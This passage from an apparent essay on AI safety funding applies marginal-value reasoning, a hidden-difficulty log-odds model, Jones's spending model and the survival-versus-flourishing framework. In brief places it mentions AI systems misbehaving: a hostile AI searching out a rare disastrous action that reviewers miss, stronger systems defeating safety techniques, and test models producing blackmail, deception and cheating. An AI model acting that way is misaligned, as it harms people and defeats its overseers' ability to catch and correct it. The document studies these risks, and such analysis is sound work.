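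Thresholds also produce corner solutions. Suppose a treaty campaign achieves nothing until it has 50 units, because it needs staff in every major capital, and then shifts 20 percentage points of probability from the race to the treaty. The campaign gains 0.20 × 80 = 16 with 50 units and nothing with 26. Equalizing the yield of the last units would mislead her here, because that rule finds the best split only when returns diminish.

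The next unit of effort can yield much less than the average unit so far. In the funder's split, the 40 units on the race gain 5.1 in total, an average of 0.13 each, but the last one gains only 0.03. The forum post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* estimated a researcher's impact by dividing the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that this confuses the average person's contribution with the next person's. If 500 people would have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, the average overstates what one more person adds.

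### Effort that helps in several futures, and effort that can wait

Some work is useful whatever happens. Suppose a unit spent on training researchers adds 1.4 points to the value of every future. Its expected gain is then 1.4, more than that of any project in the table. In each future, a specialised project would add more (2, 3 or 5 points), but the funder doesn't know which future she will get. If she adds training to her list, with its own logarithmic returns, it gets the largest share, 31 units, and the race's share falls from 40 units to 27.

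She might also save some effort until she knows which future has arrived. The first unit she saves would then go to the right project every time, with an expected gain of

0.60 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.10 × 5 = 2.6

This is more than twice what she gains by spending the same unit on the race now. So saving it is better than spending it on the race now if late effort keeps more than 46 percent (1.2/2.6) of its effect. Late effort may keep much less, because training takes years and a race may leave no time for it.

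Campaigning for the treaty can't wait, because probabilities can't be changed once the future is settled. So if the funder can save, she should put more of today's spending towards changing probabilities and making preparations that would be useless if they came late. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) makes the related point that only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives soon, while many people will have a chance to prepare for AI that arrives late.

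### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Many funders compare problems with a framework of three factors, which multiply to give the same quantity as the marginal rule:

- Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in effort.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in effort that one more unit represents.

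The shares and percentages cancel, which leaves good done per unit of effort. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows how this relates to movability. If an outcome has probability p, the unsolved part of the problem is 1 − p. With total effort E so far,

tractability = movability × E / (1 − p)

Neglectedness is proportional to 1/E, and scale is proportional to (1 − p) × V, where V is how much better the world is with the outcome than without it. Multiplying neglectedness, scale and tractability together leaves movability × V.

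Suppose earlier campaigners have spent 50 units on the treaty and the next unit still raises the treaty's probability by one percentage point. That probability is now 0.1, so the scale is 0.9 × 80 = 72. The next unit closes 0.01/0.9 of the gap and increases effort by 1/50, so tractability is about 0.56. The product is 72 × 0.56 × 1/50 = 0.8, as in the table. The 50 in tractability cancels the 1/50, so neglect adds no value in itself. It is useful evidence when nobody can estimate movability directly, because the next unit usually does more where few people have worked.

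Movability and tractability can diverge. Forethought compares raising a probability from 98 to 99 percent with raising it from 80 to 90 percent. Both efforts close half of the remaining gap to 100 percent, so they are equally tractable, but the second raises the probability by ten times as much.

For work that improves a future instead of making it more likely, the scale has to include the probability that the future happens. Two points of improvement in the race are worth more than five under the treaty, because the race has a probability of 0.60 and the treaty 0.10, which gives expected gains of 1.2 and 0.5 points. Some versions of the framework use the word "leverage" differently. Pablo (2022) records in a wiki entry that Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with a factor called leverage, which covers how existing work affects the return on more work.

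About a decade ago, the Global Priorities Project proposed applying this reasoning to AI with a model of the marginal cost-effectiveness of safety work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has funded AI safety research, published the proposal's abstract. The model would allow for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive and how it would work. It would draw on existing forecasts, the record of past predictions and interviews with experts. Max Dalton, a colleague of Cotton-Barratt, later built a model of how money and people turn into progress. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, it suited technical research best, because the effects of strategy work are hard to quantify. Relying on the model alone would therefore bias the allocation.

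### How large should the budget be?

The same rule can set the size of a budget. A society should spend more on safety as long as the next dollar does more good there than anywhere else. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies the rule to a whole economy, where the alternative to safety spending is ordinary consumption.

In his model a typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. She chooses x to maximise

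u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where u is the utility of consumption, V is the value of the rest of her life and β discounts the future. At the best x,

u′(y − x) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value the last dollar would have had as consumption. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction times the value that extinction would destroy, which is the calculation behind the treaty campaign. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* gives the general condition for two states, which also counts any change in the value of each state.

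In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, about the figure that American regulators use, and gives no weight to future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

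| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20 percent of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

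Spending is lower at 80 percent effectiveness than at 50 because less money does the job.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2 percent and varying the other main inputs. The best spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but 33.1 percent of the runs gave zero. These are corner solutions. Roughly, spending should be zero if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger, and WTP is what people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

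So the enormous sums depend on ξ, which nobody has measured. In his simulations, Jones draws it evenly from 0 to 0.99, which reflects ignorance rather than an estimate. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) raised the same issue by asking how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and added that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse. In the model, spending cannot make the danger worse, because more of it can only lower δ(x).

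Lashkari also doubts that safety spending and AI development are separate choices, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. Another doubt is that the model assumes a single known probability of disaster and a one-time decision, whereas in reality people will learn about the danger as they go.

Even so, actual spending is far below what Jones's model recommends. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for 2026 is less than a three-hundredth of that. The Alignment Project, an international research fund, has £27 million in total, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). If Jones overestimates effectiveness by a factor of two, the amount recommended in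 his model is still far more than anyone spends, but if he overestimates it by a factor of five, that amount can fall to zero.

Other economic arguments favour spending more. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, even without special concern for the far future. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a typical person would devote very large sums to reducing the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI.

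In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) asks whether governments would ever spend so much. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, the United States has spent $3 billion to lower the chance of a fatal strike on its people by 0.000012 over ten years. With 340 million people at risk, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure she takes as Jones's benchmark. Her comparison is evidence of what governments will pay, not of what they should pay. As she suggests, voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge.

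She also points out that no country keeps all the benefit of its spending, so each has a reason to let others pay. Jones's condition for spending nothing suggests how strong that reason could be. Suppose his baseline describes the whole world acting together, but a country with a fifth of the world's income acts alone and counts only its own citizens. Each percent of its GDP buys a fifth of the safety, so the result falls from 3 to 0.6. That country's best budget is zero, even though every country would gain if they all paid.

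## Should effort go to the futures in which success looks possible?

The funder was least sure how much a unit of campaigning would change the probability of a treaty, and guessed one percentage point. The size of this effect depends partly on how likely the treaty already is, because extra effort rarely changes an outcome that is almost certain or almost impossible. It also depends on how sure she is of that likelihood.

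### The hidden-difficulty model

Forethought uses the example of someone campaigning for a bill in a city council. She might give the bill even odds because the councillors are undecided, or because the mayor has already made up his mind, the councillors will follow him, and she doesn't know which side he is on. Lobbying looks more useful when the councillors are undecided, although the odds are the same.

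Forethought's hidden-difficulty model, which Carlo Leonardo Attubato developed from an idea of Cotton-Barratt's, distinguishes p, the real chance of success, from a person's opinion about p. Forethought imagines many copies of our civilisation that differ only in details nobody would notice, and takes p to be the share in which things go well. If the copies were identical and events were deterministic, p would always be 0 or 1, so p depends on how much variation one allows between the copies.

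The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. The model assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds. If L is the log-odds before any extra effort and E is the effort, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = L + αE

When p rises by a small amount, the left side rises by 1/p + 1/(1 − p) times that amount, which simplifies to 1/(p(1 − p)). One unit of effort therefore raises p by about

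movability = α × p(1 − p)

If α is 0.1, a unit of effort raises a chance of 0.50 to about 0.525, but a chance of 0.05 only to about 0.055. The graph of p against effort is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and steepest in the middle.

If the funder is unsure of p, she has to average movability over the values it might have. The average of p² equals the variance of p plus the square of its mean p̄, so

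expected movability = α[p̄ − (Var(p) + p̄²)] = α[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)]

In the council example, p̄ is 0.5 in both cases. If the undecided councillors give the bill a real chance of 0.5, the variance is zero and movability is 0.25α. If the mayor's decision makes the real chance either 0.05 or 0.95, with equal probability, the variance is 0.45² = 0.2025 and expected movability is 0.0475α, less than a fifth as much. For a given mean, uncertainty about p can only lower expected movability. It reaches zero when the outcome is already settled and we don't know which way.

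The same correction could change the funder's plans. She gave the treaty a probability of 0.1. If that is its real chance, p(1 − p) is 0.09, and her guess of one percentage point per unit implies an α of about 0.11. But suppose she thinks the major powers are either unwilling, with probability 0.9, or nearly ready to sign, with probability 0.1. If the treaty's chance is 0.02 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, the mean is still 0.1, but the average of p(1 − p) falls to 0.032. A unit of campaigning then raises the treaty's probability by 0.36 percentage points instead of one, and its expected gain drops from 0.8 to 0.29, which puts the campaign last among her four projects.

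This calculation assumes that α does not depend on p. If the unwilling governments refuse only because nobody has explained the danger to them, a unit of campaigning might shift the log-odds ten times as far as it would with governments that are nearly ready. If they refuse because their interests conflict, α may be close to zero. In either case she can't take α outside the average, and has to calculate movability separately for each possibility. In the tenfold case, using the average α overstates expected movability by about half.

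α also varies enormously from one problem to another, as Forethought says, so the model is most useful for comparing problems over which people have similar control. Forethought was surprised at how small its own corrections turned out to be. Its best guesses make preventing catastrophe look about twice as promising as before, relative to improving the futures that avoid it, and a factor of two is small beside the uncertainty about α.

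### Playing to your outs and firefighting

Many projects help only if the problem has a particular difficulty, so the funder can also choose which futures to aim at. Take *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It might be hard, middling or easy, with a 0.02, 0.50 or 0.98 chance of success. Here are invented probabilities for a pessimist, who puts the overall chance of success at 0.14, and an optimist, who puts it at 0.86:

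| Alignment is | p(1 − p) | Pessimist's probability | Product | Optimist's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.0196 | 0.80 | 0.0157 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Middling | 0.2500 | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| Easy | 0.0196 | 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.80 | 0.0157 |

If α is the same in every case, the pessimist and the optimist should both put their next unit of effort into the middling case, which is better than she expects and worse than he expects.

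Planners call these two policies *playing to your outs* and *firefighting*. The first term comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player works out which cards could still save her and plans for one of them to turn up, even if that is unlikely. Jeffrey Ladish recommends this attitude in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Firefighting means working on the minority of bad futures when most futures are fine. The choice between them depends on how likely doom seems overall. Someone who thinks it very likely should look for the few futures in which people can still win, and someone who thinks it unlikely should look for the few in which they lose. If early AI is more dangerous than late AI, the pessimist will also plan for later arrival dates than the optimist.

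Neither slogan is quite accurate. The hard case accounts for 35 percent of the optimist's total risk of failure (0.049 out of 0.14), but only 2 percent of what his effort could change. If he put his effort wherever the risk was greatest relative to its probability, he would waste it on the hard case. The pessimist can make the opposite mistake by preparing for the easy case, which accounts for 35 percent of her total chance of success but needs almost no help. How much she should focus on unlikely cases also depends on how unlikely they are. If she thought the middling case less than about 8 percent as probable as the hard one, her next unit of effort would do more in the hard case, despite its poor prospects.

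If everyone else is working on the middling case, the hard or the easy one may be a better choice. Failures can also differ in how bad they are. If alignment is easy, malicious people will also be able to build AI that reliably does what they want, so an optimist who fears misuse more than accidents may have good reason to work on the easy case.

Ladish was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, who had argued that humanity would almost certainly fail and should try to raise its log-odds of survival anyway. Effort adds α to the log-odds everywhere on the curve, so someone who counts log-odds has no reason to prefer the middling case, unlike someone who counts probability. Raising a chance from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 1/3 to 1/2 roughly doubles the odds, but the first adds 0.1 percentage points to the probability and the second adds almost 17. Counting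 log-odds may help people stay motivated, which was part of Yudkowsky's purpose, but a funder who is maximising expected value should count probability.

The comments under Ladish's post raise a more serious objection. A card player can often list every card that would save her, but nobody can list every way AI could turn out well. Someone who assumes that her plan is the only hope may ruin chances she hasn't noticed. For example, things might be less bad than she thinks, in which case an ordinary, careful approach would serve her better. Suppose a desperate plan adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success if her pessimism is justified and subtracts 20 if it isn't. She should reject the plan if she thinks there is more than a 13 percent chance (3/23) that she is too pessimistic. Another commenter worried that a hundred people playing to their own outs would work at cross-purposes. Ladish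 accepts that outs are hard to find, and says that playing to them may mean spending most of one's time searching for them.

### Reasoning backward from success

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, thinks arguing about the odds is a distraction. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* he contrasts spectators, who reason forward from causes to estimate whether things will go well, with participants, who start from success and work backward to what it requires. He argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, can't be steered, nothing else matters. In every future that matters, then, people can use powerful AI to solve their other problems.

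Software security is one of his examples. A superintelligent system could exploit any flaw in a program, so reliable security requires programs with a mathematical proof of correctness. Writing such proofs for all important software is far beyond human programmers, but AI could do it at scale. A spectator sees steerable AI and secure software as two unlikely successes, but for a participant, achieving the first makes the second achievable.

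Drexler expresses the idea as

P(solve X) = P(solve X | solve Y, solve Z)

Taken literally, this holds only if solving Y and Z doesn't change the chance of solving X, which is the opposite of his point. It makes more sense as advice to judge work on X by how it would turn out in futures where people also solve Y and Z. This is reasonable if every project under consideration is worthless unless people solve Y and Z. The probability of solving them then multiplies every project's value equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

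The likelihood of steerable superintelligence still matters if some projects pay off in other futures. A campaign to delay superintelligence until people know how to steer it is most useful in the futures that Drexler sets aside. To compare that campaign with work on secure software, the funder has to estimate how likely those futures are.

Forethought supports a weaker version of Drexler's rule, which is that when several factors multiply, people working on one should act optimistically about the others. Suppose a good future requires both alignment and a treaty, and the treaty's chance of success is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. One alignment project raises the chance of alignment by two percentage points, but only if the treaty's chance is 0.1. Another raises it by one point, but only if the treaty's chance is 0.6. Their expected gains are 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001 and 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.6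 = 0.003, so the second project is worth three times as much, although it raises the chance of alignment by half as much. This calculation includes the chance that the treaty fails.

In 2022, Yudkowsky warned that this kind of optimism can lead people to make one unlikely assumption after another. Someone meets an unwelcome fact, reasons that if it is true everyone is doomed anyway, and decides to assume it is false. Then she does the same with another. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a probability of 0.3, she is planning for a future with a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. He thought a person could reasonably make at most one such assumption, and that in practice people don't keep count. They also neglect work that would prepare them to benefit from a lucky surprise, which is unlikely to be the one they assumed.

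Drexler's reply depends on the assumptions not being independent. If the first has a probability of 0.3 and each of the others has a probability c given the ones before it, all three hold with a probability of 0.3c². With c at 0.8 that is 0.192, about seven times the 0.027 for three independent assumptions at 0.3 each. With c at 1, all three are as likely to hold as the first alone. So the funder should ask whether the earlier successes would make each further assumption true.

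They plausibly would for secure software, provided the help comes in time. A weaker AI system could exploit software flaws years before anyone has a superintelligence to repair them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point in *AI Survival Stories* about using AI to make AI safer. Even if safety usually stays ahead of danger, new capabilities will sometimes arrive before the defences against them, and the risk from those delays accumulates over a long period.

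Peace between rival powers is a harder case for Drexler. A steerable system does what its owner wants, and its owner may want to win an arms race, so success at steering might even make peace less likely. Ladish usefully distinguishes assumptions that are merely comfortable from things that must go right for people to survive. Working on one necessary step is reasonable even if the others look unlikely, as long as the funder accounts for their low probability when estimating the work's value.

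### When should researchers assume the worst?

Alignment researchers often assume that whatever can go wrong will, rather than making convenient assumptions. They do this for several reasons, which don't all support the same allocation of resources.

The assumption is realistic when an opponent is looking for a weakness. If one action in a million is disastrous, a system that chooses at random will probably do no harm for a long time. A hostile AI system would search for that action, and ten human reviewers might well miss it. Training, by contrast, does not search for the most dangerous result. It may still produce a dangerous system if most of the possible results are dangerous, but if half were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about even.

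Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know that usually nobody does. The assumption is simple, and a method that works under it will also work in easier conditions. Similarly, an alignment researcher may assume that she can't inspect a model's internal workings, even if she doesn't believe it, because she wants a method that doesn't rely on inspection.

Optimists have a further reason to focus on worlds that are worse than they expect, because their effort does the most good there. When a critic calls a researcher's scenario far-fetched, the force of the objection depends on why she is studying it. If an opponent chooses the scenario, its rarity under ordinary conditions offers no protection. If she chose it because her effort would matter most there, the value of her work is proportional to the scenario's probability. Sometimes she is right to worry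 even though each scenario is far-fetched. A terrorist who joins the team labelling training data and corrupts it is an unlikely cause of catastrophe, but if there are a hundred independent scenarios, each with a 1 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent.

Critics of worst-case thinking object that most of its assumptions make alignment impossible to solve, just as no machine learning method predicts well in every conceivable world. Defenders reply that researchers can aim for a weaker guarantee, such as predicting nearly as well as the best rule in a fixed set. The critics prefer assumptions that are based on experiments and that they expect to remain true for more powerful systems.

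One critic illustrated the disagreement with Redwood Research, a safety organisation that was trying to make language models reliable against any attack. He expected full success to be impossible with the methods of the day, but he was glad Redwood was trying because people would learn something from the attempt. For a funder, this means that a project with almost no chance of meeting its stated goal can still have a respectable α if its by-products are useful in easier worlds.

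### Four survival stories

Drexler assumes that a good future must include superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues list four ways in which humanity could survive for the next few thousand years, and two of them involve never building extremely powerful AI:

- In a technical plateau, the science is too difficult.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
- Under alignment, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
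- Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

One success is enough, so the chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. Each chance has to be conditional on the earlier stories having failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
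|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 65.6% |

They conclude that anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident in at least some of the stories. For someone who gives each story a chance between 0.05 and 0.25, they put the risk at roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent (0.75⁴).

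The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent assumes that each story still has a 50 percent chance after the earlier ones have failed. If a person thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right, each story considered separately also has a 50 percent chance, but the chance of destruction is the average of 0.01 percent and 65.6 percent, or about 33 percent. The failure of the first story would be evidence for the pessimist's view and would lower the next story's chance from 50 to 18 percent. People who estimate each story in isolation will tend to forget this. The estimate also depends on how many stories are counted. Adding a fifth with a 50 percent chance would halve the moderate optimist's risk, even if there were no good reason to add it.

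The hidden-difficulty model shows which story deserves the next unit. Let s be the conditional chance that one story succeeds, and D the chance of destruction. Raising s by a small amount lowers D by that amount times D/(1 − s). A unit of effort raises s by αs(1 − s), so it lowers D by

αs(1 − s) × D/(1 − s) = α × s × D

If α is the same for every story, effort achieves the most when spent on the most likely one. The alignment fan gives alignment a probability of 0.50 and a cultural plateau 0.20, so a unit of effort achieves two and a half times as much on alignment. A technical plateau gets no effort, however likely it is, because nobody can make the science harder.

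If success requires several things at once, as in Drexler's account, the advice reverses. The chance of success, S, is the product of the chances of meeting each requirement. A unit spent on a requirement with chance s adds α × (1 − s) × S to S, so the least likely requirement should come first. A funder therefore has to know whether her projects are alternative routes to safety or parts of a single route before she decides to back what looks possible.

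The stories also require different kinds of work. Cappelen and colleagues think alignment might depend partly on treating AI systems well and giving them rights, so that the systems have less reason to compete with us. Oversight needs tools for detecting and disabling misaligned systems. Cappelen and colleagues suggest pursuing a cultural plateau through "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near misses to win support for a ban.

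Safety work aimed at one story can make another less likely. In one example, a safety technique stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system defeats the technique and destroys humanity. For the alignment fan, raising the chance of oversight by one percentage point lowers the risk of destruction by 0.36 points. If the same work also made a ban one point less likely, that would raise the risk by 0.27 points and cancel three quarters of the gain.

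The size of that loss is guesswork, because nobody knows how reliably accidents lead to bans. Cappelen and colleagues don't claim people should let accidents happen, since the harm is certain and the effect on a ban may be negligible. Campaigning after an accident that nobody managed to prevent avoids the problem, as does publicising near misses, which can alarm people without killing anyone.

### Covering several levels of difficulty

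A funder who can't tell how hard alignment is may prefer to support work suited to every level of difficulty. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out such a plan in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). In the optimistic case, existing methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, would largely suffice. The intermediate case would need much more research. In the pessimistic case, alignment might be impossible, and the main task would be to recognise this and gather evidence that could persuade the rest of the world of it.

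That last goal fits the hidden-difficulty model well. If nobody can solve alignment, more work on it achieves nothing, but a convincing warning could make a ban more likely. Some projects served several cases. Anthropic's research on the internal workings of models was a long shot aimed at the pessimistic case, but it could also help people find out which case they were in. Anthropic gave no probabilities for the three cases, so outsiders could not check whether its spending matched its beliefs.

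By late 2025 the optimistic case had gained some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that alignment would be comparatively easy, about as hard as inventing the steam engine, if it only required training away bad behaviour that people can detect. But he still thought it very possible that alignment was as hard as the Apollo programme, and saw little evidence ruling that out. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, said that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models weren't really superhuman yet. Experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour had also produced blackmail, deception and cheating.

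Good behaviour in weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones, because it is likely whether alignment is easy, intermediate or hard. Suppose a funder gives each case a probability of one third, and thinks well-behaved models had a 0.9 chance of appearing if alignment is easy, 0.8 if it is intermediate and 0.6 if it is hard. After seeing such models, she should update her probabilities to 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, which hardly justifies abandoning the hard case. A small play-money market, *How difficult will Anthropic say the AI alignment problem is?*, forecasts only what the company will say. It has put 56 percent on Anthropic choosing the intermediate case before 2030 and 11 percent on the easy one.

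A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that since Anthropic was doing so well, everyone else should work on something other than alignment. Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working and that current models were quite well aligned, but he expected the problem to get harder. An outside funder can accept both views and still support alignment research at the harder levels. AI companies will pay to make today's models behave because customers want that, so her money adds little there. It could also do harm if alignment is hard, since methods that improve a model's visible behaviour may hide its faults while making it more useful and more widely used. But nobody can yet test research for the hard case on the systems it is meant for. Each step costs more and may turn out to be worthless, so she should discount the research's α.

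## Should effort prevent catastrophe or improve the futures in which it is avoided?

Most alignment research aims to prevent a disaster. A funder can instead try to improve the futures in which no disaster happens, for example by working on which values AI systems should have, whether they should have legal rights, or how to stop a small group from using them to seize power. In the marginal rule, preventing a disaster changes the probabilities of outcomes, while this other work changes how good the outcomes are.

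### The survival and flourishing model

The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that the two kinds of work deserve roughly equal priority. He and the economist Philip Trammell give the reasoning in Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), with a model in which

EV ≈ S × F

*Survival*, S, is the probability that no event this century locks in a future of almost no value. *Flourishing*, F, is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The "best feasible" future is the 99.99th percentile of how well a person thinks things could go. "Almost no value" means within 0.1 percentage points of zero, which is the value of extinction. An AI takeover that spares humanity but leaves a worthless world therefore counts as a failure to survive.

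The model starts from two possibilities, survival and catastrophe, and drops catastrophe because its value is close to zero. It also drops everything before 2100, on the view that nearly all value lies in the far future. Finally, it treats the chance of surviving later centuries as a constant that nobody can affect, so that it cancels out of every comparison. For small changes, the marginal rule gives

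ΔEV ≈ F × ΔS + S × ΔF

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate with survival (S) at 0.8 and flourishing (F) at 0.1, which gives an expected value (S × F) of 0.08. One more percentage point of survival raises it to 0.081, and one more point of flourishing raises it to 0.088. The point of flourishing adds 8 times as much, which is the ratio S/F.

One point is a twentieth of the shortfall in survival but only a ninetieth of the shortfall in flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal shares of each shortfall. Closing 1 percent of the gap in survival raises S by 0.002 and expected value by 0.0002. Closing 1 percent of the gap in flourishing raises F by 0.009 and expected value by 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. In general the ratio is

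S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

or the odds of S divided by the odds of F (4 divided by 1/9). Raising F from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as eliminating the whole risk of catastrophe.

The comparison is very sensitive to the two inputs. These are the values that Forethought considers reasonable, along with the illustration:

| S | F | One point of F, relative to one point of S | Same share of the shortfall |
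|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher figures and settle on a ratio of about 100 for the last column.

### How good would an ordinary surviving future be?

These ratios depend on F being low. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that F is low, partly because a future's value may be the product of many factors, so a serious failure in any one of them would eliminate most of the value. Five independent factors that each average 63 percent would give an F of about 10 percent.

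If a future is 10 percent as good as the best one, a person who maximises expected value should be indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of the best future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. MacAskill himself finds such gambles hard to accept. He describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a very large population lives happily and freely, without war, until the Sun dies. If value grows in proportion to resources, this future captures almost none of the possible value, because civilisation could reach about 10²² stars. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), he said that giving up this utopia for a 10 percent chance of one twenty times as large seemed problematic.

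Someone who shares that reaction may think that value has an upper limit and that a common-sense utopia comes close to it. If she also thinks survivors will probably build something like that utopia, her F might be 0.6. With S still at 0.8, a point of flourishing is then worth 1.3 times a point of survival, and closing a given share of the flourishing shortfall is worth 2.7 times as much as closing the same share of the survival shortfall. So two people can agree on every forecast and still differ by a factor of more than ten in the priority they give flourishing over survival.

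### What can effort change?

The size of a shortfall does not show how much of it a funder could close. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel. Taken literally, these guesses leave flourishing ahead by the factor of 100 from scale alone. MacAskill claims only that flourishing and survival are "in the same ballpark", because he regards tractability as the weakest part of his case.

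He has several reasons for doubt. Almost everyone wants to stay alive, so clearer evidence of danger could bring prevention a lot of money and votes. Few people care how a civilisation thousands of years from now will use distant stars, and some would oppose reforms that cost them something, such as rights for AI systems. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission, but rules on AI rights or outer space need governments, often several. Some of these questions will also arise only later, when much more capable AI systems could work on them.

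But AI takeover once looked intractable too. MacAskill recalls that there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate to, and that he was very sceptical until research and new organisations made the field tractable. Forethought also argues that tractability varies less than people think. Suppose returns are logarithmic and doubling the effort solves a tenth of a typical problem. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to make the same progress. Few problems are that intractable unless they are impossible in principle or nobody has any plan for solving them. But this argument also makes it harder to believe that flourishing is a good cause if it is 100 times less tractable than survival.

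The hidden-difficulty model gives another way to compare them. Suppose a unit of effort adds the same amount α to the log-odds of survival as to the log-odds of flourishing. Here F has to stand for the chance of reaching a mostly great future, and every other future counts as worthless. A unit of effort on survival then adds αS(1 − S) × F, and a unit on flourishing adds αF(1 − F) × S. Flourishing therefore wins by a factor of

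(1 − F) / (1 − S) = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

This is a much smaller advantage than 36. Effort would be better spent on survival if people had less than 22 percent as much control over the log-odds of flourishing as over those of survival.

Uncertainty about the real odds narrows the gap further. Forethought's best guess is that our civilisation's real chance of flourishing is most likely close to zero, with perhaps a 10 percent chance that it lies between 0.1 and 0.95 and a small chance that it is close to 1. This uncertainty lowers the expected movability of flourishing by about 60 percent. The expected movability of survival falls by less because people know more about survival. Nuclear near misses suggest that it isn't guaranteed, and it is easy to imagine humanity surviving if technology stalls at about its present level. Forethought therefore applies a twofold correction in favour of survival,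 which reduces flourishing's advantage from 4.5 to about 2.3. For work on flourishing to be at least as valuable as work on survival, people now need at least 44 percent as much control over flourishing as over survival.

Nobody has measured either kind of control, so the model can't settle which priority is better, but it does show that the choice is much closer than the scale argument suggests. For an individual donor, the answer may depend on what other donors fund. Forethought notes that, unlike work on AI takeover and pandemics, many projects to improve surviving futures are ones Open Philanthropy would not want to fund, so other donors' money is more useful for them.

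### When dangerous worlds are also bad ones

So far, we have assumed that a rescued world's future is as good as the average surviving future. But a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run, and its future may be poor even if it survives.

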